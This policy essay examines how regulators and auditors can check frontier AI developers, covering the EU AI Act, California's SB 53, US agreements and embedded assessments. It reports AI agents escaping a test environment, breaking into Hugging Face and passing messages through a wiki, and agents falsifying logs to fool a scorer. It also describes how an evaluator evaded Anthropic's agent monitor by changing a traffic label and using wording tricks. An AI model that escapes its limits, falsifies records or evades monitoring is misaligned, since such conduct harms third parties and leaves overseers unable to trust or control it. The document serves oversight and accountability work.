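Traffic patterns could help a regulator answer a few narrow questions. If a government had ordered a company to withdraw a model, traffic matching that model's known pattern would suggest that the model was still answering customers. A sudden change in the pattern might suggest that the company had replaced an approved model, or only that it had updated its software. Both checks require reference recordings of the model, so they can't identify a secret one. For a public service, it would usually be easier to open an account and ask the model questions.

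Checking safeguards is much harder. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the classifier recognised 71% of the adversarial requests from the answers alone, and about a third of the answers it flagged as adversarial were false alarms. One in six prompts in that test was adversarial. Such requests are presumably far rarer in ordinary use, so false alarms would far outnumber real cases. Even a correct flag wouldn't show whether the model refused or gave dangerous help, which is what the regulator needs to know, because a short encrypted answer could be either a refusal or a brief set of instructions.

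The signals reveal even less about training. The classifier could distinguish the two models that shared a base, but the packets did not show that one of them had extra training in science, which the experimenters knew from the models' published descriptions. Customers' traffic also would not show how much compute a training run used or which tests the developer ran before release.

To collect these signals at scale, an agency would have to record the traffic of everyone who uses the service, probably with the help of internet providers. It would be monitoring customers, most of whom have done nothing of interest to the regulator, to enforce rules that apply to the company. McDonald and Bar Or warn that oppressive governments could use the same technique to find people who ask about protests, banned material, elections or journalism. A regulator that came to depend on the leak would also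 have a reason to discourage padding, which would leave customers exposed to other eavesdroppers.

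## Does the same limit apply inside an AI developer's data centres?

Encrypted traffic reveals little about training, but a regulator with legal powers doesn't have to rely on it. The developer holds the keys to its own data centres, and the regulator can require it to provide access. For enforcement, the third step of the argument is therefore wrong to treat those data centres as one more encrypted network that nobody else can read.

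### The developer can read its own records

An AI developer can usually read its own files, unlike a messaging company that lacks the keys and so has nothing readable to give the police. Its engineers read training logs to see whether a run is going well. A regulator who wants these records therefore does not need to break any encryption. The main exceptions are work sealed inside a trusted execution environment and records that the company never kept or has deleted. A duty to keep records, like the one enforced against the banks, would deal with deleted logs.

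Developers are also much easier to find than criminals with phones. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who wants EU regulators to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on these companies, had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An office that size could not watch everyone who uses WhatsApp, but it could assign several people to each leading developer. These developers also depend on large data centres that they cannot move quickly, and they want to sell their products in the countries that regulate them.

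The law can then compel them to open their records. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So outside access to a developer depends mostly on permission and trust, and only a little on cryptography. This is true of a named company within a government's legal reach, but much less so of a secret project or a developer in a country that won't cooperate, because the regulator then has nobody to serve an order on.

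An auditor whom a company lets in may still be unable to tell whether the company followed the rule. The auditor needs permission to look, and enough time and equipment to do it. The records must be complete, covering other clusters, copies of the weights and internal use. Somebody also has to interpret them, because it is often unclear from a log or a file of weights whether the company complied.

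### What outsiders knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were neither in training nor serving customers at the time. Several groups have since published accounts of the incident, which makes it unusually easy to compare what people inside and outside OpenAI knew.

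Hugging Face could see only the part of the attack that reached its own machines. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face already suspected that an AI agent had acted on its own. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* relays OpenAI's account, in which its security team noticed odd activity on its side, Hugging Face's team stopped it on theirs, and the two teams then got in touch.

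OpenAI's internal records went back much further. Its technical report on the incident describes agents finding an unexpected way to message one another in May and causing an outage in early July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Hugging Face couldn't see into OpenAI's systems, so it had no access to these warnings.

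Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reports. Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July. Foo (2026) quotes one as saying two companies had told the Commission about incidents before making them public. One was OpenAI, and the other was Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. Benifei may have meant that Parliament and the public learned from the blog post. On either account, the Commission relied on the company to tell it.

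### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and one from another independent firm (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. Those entries came to more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's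 models for the analysis.

The records showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Nobody could have inferred that goal from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

OpenAI set most of the terms of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" after the incident.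 Encryption was one obstacle, but OpenAI had applied it and could presumably reverse it under a legal order.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to thirty. It also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of their drafting decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

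OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first "embedded" assessors, who work on site. They too are there at OpenAI's invitation.

### Checking that nothing is missing

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had helped on the message board without attacking Hugging Face themselves. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

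To test how complete the larger collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had pieces missing, so they put their coverage of that activity at a bit over 90%.

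This is a sensible check, but it can't find everything. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 messages, the rule of three would allow up to 3% of the board's messages, or about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 text messages, to come from agents outside the collection. The investigators could also sample only from a board they knew about, so the check can't measure how much the agents communicated through other channels. Searches of the transcripts suggested that those channels carried only a small minority of the messages.

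Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that researchers searching the internet for stray AI agents had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki to pass messages to one another. An OpenAI spokesperson said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That is reasonable, but it means that a thorough investigation of one incident can reveal nothing about another.

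The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers found the activity, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office. It also cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything. It isn't clear how the two claims fit together. If OpenAI missed the activity, it had nothing to report. If its leaders knew, a regulator could have demanded the information, but only if it already suspected something.

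### Why a negative is so hard to prove

Complete logs matter most when a rule forbids something. One genuine log entry can prove that a company carried out a banned training run, but entries that show only permitted work can't rule one out, because the run may be in an entry the company left out or on a cluster the auditor doesn't know about. For chips, an auditor can at least look for chip-hours that the logs don't account for.

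An inventory can't reveal whether someone has copied a model's weights, because copying leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. To show that nobody has copied it, the company needs a full record of who opened the files and what left its network. A promise to delete a model is also hard to check, because an auditor can watch the company delete one copy but can't see whether somebody kept another.

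Records can also be false, and in July the agents themselves falsified some. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show something other than what it had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, which the agents said were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. They also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board. However, by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, the agents had gained enough control over the system that stored it to make this feasible. An AI developer's auditor therefore has to ask not only whether the company has altered its records, as a bank's auditor would, but also whether the AI has altered them without the company noticing.

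### Reading the logs

Complete and genuine logs may still be too long for anyone to read. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 30 years to finish.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow. In one case an analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them, but were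 not confident they would have noticed.

The human investigators also made mistakes. They kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in the messages and assumed it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The logs still established many facts, including which models took part and roughly when each agent joined. They are less conclusive on questions such as whether OpenAI had assessed the risks properly, because the answer depends on what its managers knew and what a careful company would have done.

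### Reading the weights

An auditor with a full copy of the weights can run the model on any input and see every number in it, but the numbers have no labels. Producing a single word takes billions of multiplications and additions, and a fact or habit is usually spread across many weights that also help to produce other behaviour. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they can't yet read the weights and list everything the model will do.

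Auditors therefore rely heavily on running the model, which again makes it hard to prove a negative. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 100,000 test prompts. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would give 3,000 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If somebody has trained the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the testers are very unlikely to type that phrase by chance.

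The weights reveal even less about how the developer trained the model. A common rule of thumb for the compute used in training is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

An auditor can count the weights in a model's file, but the file need not record how many tokens the developer used for training. For a model with 100 billion weights, training on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on 20 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so two models with files of the same size could fall on opposite sides of that threshold. The auditor could get the number of tokens from the training logs if those logs could be trusted.

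How much trouble each problem causes depends on the claim the auditor is checking:

| Claim | What the auditor needs to see | What might be missing | What is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run stayed below a compute limit | Training logs and chip records | Part of the run, on another cluster | Which jobs count as one run |
| A deployed model refuses dangerous requests | The model, its filters and samples of real use | Another version that some customers receive | Failures too rare to appear in tests |
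| Nobody has copied the weights | Records of access and outgoing data | Copies made on a machine that keeps no logs | Whether an employee's download was legitimate |
| Staff use unreleased models only as the rules allow | A list of models and logs of their use | A model that is not on the list | What an agent was trying to do |

### The case for secrecy and self-reporting

Developers have a good reason to keep outsiders away from their model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a copy in a regulator's office would give thieves another target. If several governments each demanded a copy, the model would be only as safe as the least careful government kept it. Escrowed encryption keys carry a similar risk. Logs can also be sensitive because they may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

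A developer's need to protect its secrets is a strong argument against handing over copies, but a weaker one against inspection. Wijk and colleagues studied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises without having a copy of the main model. A developer can keep its secrets from the public while showing them to a few inspectors, though each inspector is one more person who might leak them.

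Some people think that regulators hardly need to inspect AI companies, as long as the companies must report incidents and pay for the harm they cause. A company knows its own systems best, and the threat of a large bill gives it a reason to look for problems. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has endorsed the liability half of this view, calling the Hugging Face breach "the responsibility of the OpenAI management" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). He was talking about blame, and did not say that liability makes inspection unnecessary.

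The July case partly supports this view. OpenAI admitted responsibility within days of Hugging Face's announcement, briefed the Commission and brought in outside investigators. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Like a customer's saved messages in a case against a bank, its records gave outsiders some evidence that the company under suspicion did not control. By contrast, a training run that exceeds a compute limit may have no victim to notice it.

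The German wiki is a harder case for liability. The Next Web points out that nobody stole anything there and nobody has shown measurable harm, so there was little to sue over and no obvious deadline for reporting it. Liability can also discourage honest reports, because a company's admission may become evidence against it in court.

The EU's reporting duty also has gaps. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says it never released the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) nevertheless concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident, though it warns that the duty may not cover future ones. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports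 that, according to the Commission, OpenAI also filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that after the wiki case, members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to use its new powers and stop relying on companies to report themselves. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

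The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Encryption did not stop the Commission from getting replies, but its lawyers may have more trouble showing that the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during internal tests.

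## What can governments and auditors demand to see?

The Commission could send OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions because EU law obliges them to answer. Most other access to AI developers rests on weaker authority. As of early December 2026, California's AI law requires developers to disclose certain information but gives the state no right to verify it on site. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements with companies.

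### The EU's powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires it to write, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

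*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly one large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface programmers use to send prompts to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

That wording left developers some room to argue about how far access goes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of binding rules from 20 July, removes most of that room. Access can extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing the system's state while someone is using it. It can be as broad as any access the developer gives its own employees.

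The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This makes it harder for the developer to study the tests and prepare for them. The developer still knows which connection belongs to the Commission and could route it to a better-behaved model. To rule that out, evaluators would have to compare the weights they tested with the weights used to serve customers.

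Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, provided there is initial evidence of a breach.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The 3% applies once turnover passes €500 million, and comes to €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for breaking the rules as for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Refusing access therefore doesn't lower the maximum fine, whereas for the banks, silence could be cheaper than a proven breach. The Commission sets each fine case by case,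 though, and may still punish a refusal more lightly.

The Commission first used these powers in the week of 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She said some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies. A larger group received questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, puts the total at more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

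### Where the EU's powers run out

The AI Office's first choice is to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. This approach probably gets answers faster from a company that wants to comply, but it delays enforcement against one that doesn't.

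The powers are also stronger for deployment than for training. Once a model is on the EU market, the Commission can test it, restrict it or have it recalled. The Commission learns of a training run mainly from the developer, which must notify it once the developer knows it is building one of the most advanced models. The Commission can then ask for training records under Article 91, if it knows what to ask for. A developer that trained a model purely for its own use might argue that the Act doesn't apply, much as OpenAI could point to the exemption for tests before release.

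These articles also do not let officials enter an office unannounced, search it and question the people there, as the Commission's competition inspectors can. A request under Article 91 goes to the company, which writes the answer, often through its lawyers. Employee-level access to a model's systems would reveal a good deal, but the Commission must first issue a formal decision stating what it wants to see and by when.

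Staff numbers limit all of this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 who worked on compliance and AI safety in July 2026. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but it must first check any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and whether they can protect secrets.

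### What California can verify

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

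Some reports go only to the state. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Unlike most other rules, this one covers models that no customer has ever used.

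All of this is binding, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to test a model, inspect a data centre or send in an auditor. Officials can check a company's reports against one another, against public incidents and against what whistleblowers tell them. The attorney general can also use general powers to demand documents in an investigation, but needs some reason to open one.

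*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know most about their own technology, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law has done more to set out the companies' role than to provide for verification. The report calls it a critical first step, but concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and has to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

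New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with it.

### Washington's agreements and bills

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

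A developer that declines a voluntary test therefore has to consider how the government might respond. But the power to delay a release is a poor substitute for a right to read records, because it gives the government leverage just before deployment and very little during the months of training beforehand. Outsiders also can't tell how much the government's testers see. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

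The White House has a separate accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates the six companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

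These pledges are voluntary too, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, even if the auditor had not yet opened any logs.

Congress may eventually make access mandatory. In December 2026 the newsletter Transformer compared three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards.

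| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Binding in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, models, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports; incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to the state | Yes, but with no right to inspect |
| Federal pre-release framework | Models, up to 30 days before release | No, though the government has used export controls against a developer |
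| White House accord | Whatever each company lets its own auditor see | No |
| MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills | Evaluation results; under the SAFE AI Act, the inside of the company | No, none has passed |

### Querying a model, opening it up and reading the records

"Access" can mean anything from a chatbot login to a desk in the developer's office. Most outside evaluators so far have had little more than a chatbot login provides. They send prompts to a model through an API, before or after its release, and study the answers. Developers sometimes supply a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

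Querying a deployed model takes few resources and works well for checking rules about its behaviour. A regulator can test whether a model explains how to make a nerve agent by asking it several thousand times in different ways.

With deeper access, an evaluator may see the model's internals, such as the score it gives each possible next word, or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. An evaluator who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. This helps when the model refuses a task and the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to do it. If a small amount of extra training produces expert answers, the model probably already had the ability.

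Snapshots of a model taken during training can reveal tendencies that don't show in the finished version. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. Other tendencies can increase during training and then become hidden because the model stops writing them down or learns to phrase them innocently. An evaluator who receives only the final version would see no sign of them.

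Even complete access to a model's internals doesn't show what people and software did around it. That information is in logs, documents and employees' memories. For example, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let a model's private reasoning influence its rewards in 8% of training episodes, which may have taught it to reason less openly. An outsider could hardly have worked out that figure from the model's weights.

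Auditors need to check records against the systems they describe, because the records alone can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal AI traffic escaped monitoring, but that small share included the most important case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a type of cybersecurity test on which the relevant monitors did not run.

Querying a public model, with some sampling of real use, may be enough to check compliance with a rule on the model's outputs. Checking rules on training requires logs and snapshots, and checking rules on internal use requires someone to observe the company at work.

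### Working inside the company

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and they usually work in the developer's office. Embedding inspectors is ordinary practice in some other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

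METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system monitored traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator found that changing a single setting removed the label and left the agent's traffic largely unmonitored. Because of a bug, the system also failed to monitor agents that received work from another agent. Simple wording tricks reliably fooled the monitoring model, even when the evaluator had given it a warning about them.

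METR described the labelling flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence for having auditors work inside the company. An outsider could have sent prompts to Claude for a year without learning that the label existed, and a copy of the monitoring system built for remote testing might not have reproduced the mistake.

Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to do more than find flaws of this kind. Evaluators can ask an engineer to explain a strange log entry, follow up an unexpected answer the same afternoon, and compare written policy with practice. They can also test whether a repair works. If something goes wrong later, they already have contracts, laptops and some idea of where to look, which would have saved time in July.

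Those expectations are based on little experience, since only METR's pilot and the six-day OpenAI investigation had taken place when they wrote in September. As far as they knew, nobody had yet tried an embedded assessment of the security controls that confine a company's agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting evaluators with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a similar commitment.

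### Seven choices

How much such an arrangement is worth depends on its terms. Charnock and colleagues work through seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle:

| Question | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can reach; model alignment (whether models behave as intended); other areas | At least the three named areas |
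| How do they gather information? | Direct access to systems, staff and documents | All three, matching what comparable employees get |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer wishes, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus investigations after serious incidents or big changes |
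| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; government later, if the other routes fail |

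They want the developer to grant any relevant request for access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators. This would be a large change, since the July investigators at OpenAI worked under much tighter limits.

The failure of a voluntary arrangement can be hardest to notice at the publication stage. One option they describe is an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings while the public learns only that an assessment happened. They recognise that this might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they recommend instead that the developer have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, and that the evaluators have the final say over the text and note any redaction that affects their conclusions. This is a much better choice, because a reader who knows only that evaluators spent three months at a company may well assume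 that they found nothing wrong.

The weakest recommendation is that evaluators take an unresolved danger to the company's board, with escalation outside the company left as a later improvement because developers might refuse to host anyone who could report them. This is realistic when developers host evaluators voluntarily, but an evaluator could discover a breach of the law and have no agreed way to tell the regulator. EU officials could partly close this gap, because Article 91 probably lets them demand the unredacted report from the developer once they know it exists.

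### Trade secrets

Evaluators working inside a company learn things beyond what they came to evaluate. They overhear conversations, and staff tell them things over lunch that the company's lawyers would not have agreed to release. Some of this is know-how, such as how a team approaches a hard training problem, and restricting evaluators to a locked room can't stop them from remembering it after they leave.

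Other industries face the same risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer and may not take copies away. An AI developer can have evaluators work on company laptops, log what they open, and screen their notes before they leave. It can show a random sample of its training data and training tasks, because much of their commercial value comes from having them in bulk.

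Working on site can be safer than working remotely. Remote evaluators need passwords or keys that work over the internet, and stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers get into organisations. AI companies' own researchers can often take their know-how to a rival, whereas a contract can make evaluators wait before they join one. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less of a risk than employees in some respects.

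None of this makes leaks impossible, so developers have good reason to insist on small, vetted teams and tight handling rules.

Developers also worry that embarrassing findings may become evidence. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An AI company that invites evaluators in could likewise create a document that its opponents later use in court, a risk that a rival avoids by inviting nobody. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of a court demand and to ask for confidential treatment, but the company that invites them remains at a disadvantage unless the law requires both companies to let evaluators in.

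### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it, so an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The White House accord has this problem because each company hires its own auditor, and the Illinois audit has it too.

Evaluators face pressures besides money. The unpaid investigators at OpenAI could still lose future invitations, and evaluators who spend a year in the same office as the people they are assessing may come to like them or hope to work with them.

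The usual remedies each address part of this problem. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. Nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to declare their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. They oppose banning everyone with past connections to an AI company, because that would leave so few people with the skills.

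The AI Office is working on a way to score how independent and qualified outside evaluators are. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 where experts from 19 organisations discussed a first version. Among other things, evaluators should be free of the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. A score might stop a company from seeking out the most lenient evaluator, though it won't remove the incentive to do so.

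A cleaner arrangement is for the regulator to choose the evaluators, as the Commission can under Article 92. The developer may still object to an expert's independence or qualifications.

### Too few people, and findings that go stale

Embedding evaluators in companies takes up scarce specialists. METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered only some of the monitoring questions that Charnock and colleagues list, and monitoring is one of their three areas. If a continuous assessment needed two people for each area, six companies would need 36 evaluators, plus more for rotation. The third area also calls for people who could hold senior alignment jobs at the companies. The evaluators' organisations already test models before release, and that work may go undone if their staff move into a company's office. Having AI systems do the reading, as in July, saves some labour, but skilled people still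 have to check the results.

The accord makes six companies hire auditors in the same month, so some will probably end up with an experienced audit firm that knows little about AI. Such a firm can still do ordinary audit work, such as checking who opened a file or whether a board met, but it won't find a mislabelled stream of agent traffic.

Developers constantly change their models, permissions and monitoring, so an audit's findings may soon be out of date. METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A new tool or model could open a similar gap the following week.

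The main argument for keeping evaluators on site permanently is that they see how a company operates on ordinary days. A team that visits for three weeks every quarter leaves ten weeks in which nobody independent is looking, and a company that knows the dates can tidy up beforehand. Surprise visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would make that harder but are awkward to arrange when every visitor needs vetting and a laptop. Permanent evaluators become less independent as they grow familiar with the company, so colleagues who don't work on site should review their findings.

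Audit findings on compliance with training rules are less likely to go out of date. If the logs survive, an auditor can still establish in December whether a training run in March exceeded a compute limit. Judgements about safeguards on deployed or internal models go out of date quickly, so certificates for those safeguards should expire after a short period.

### When only an employee knows

Evaluators with the same access as a company's internal risk team won't see a project that the company hides from that team. They could notice unexplained chip use or a meeting that nobody will discuss, but they would learn of the project fastest if someone working on it spoke up.

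The AI Office has run an online channel since November 2025 where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Encryption protects the reports, so in this case it helps the regulator learn what a company would rather not disclose. Since August 2026 the EU's general law on whistleblowers has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act, though it probably does little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

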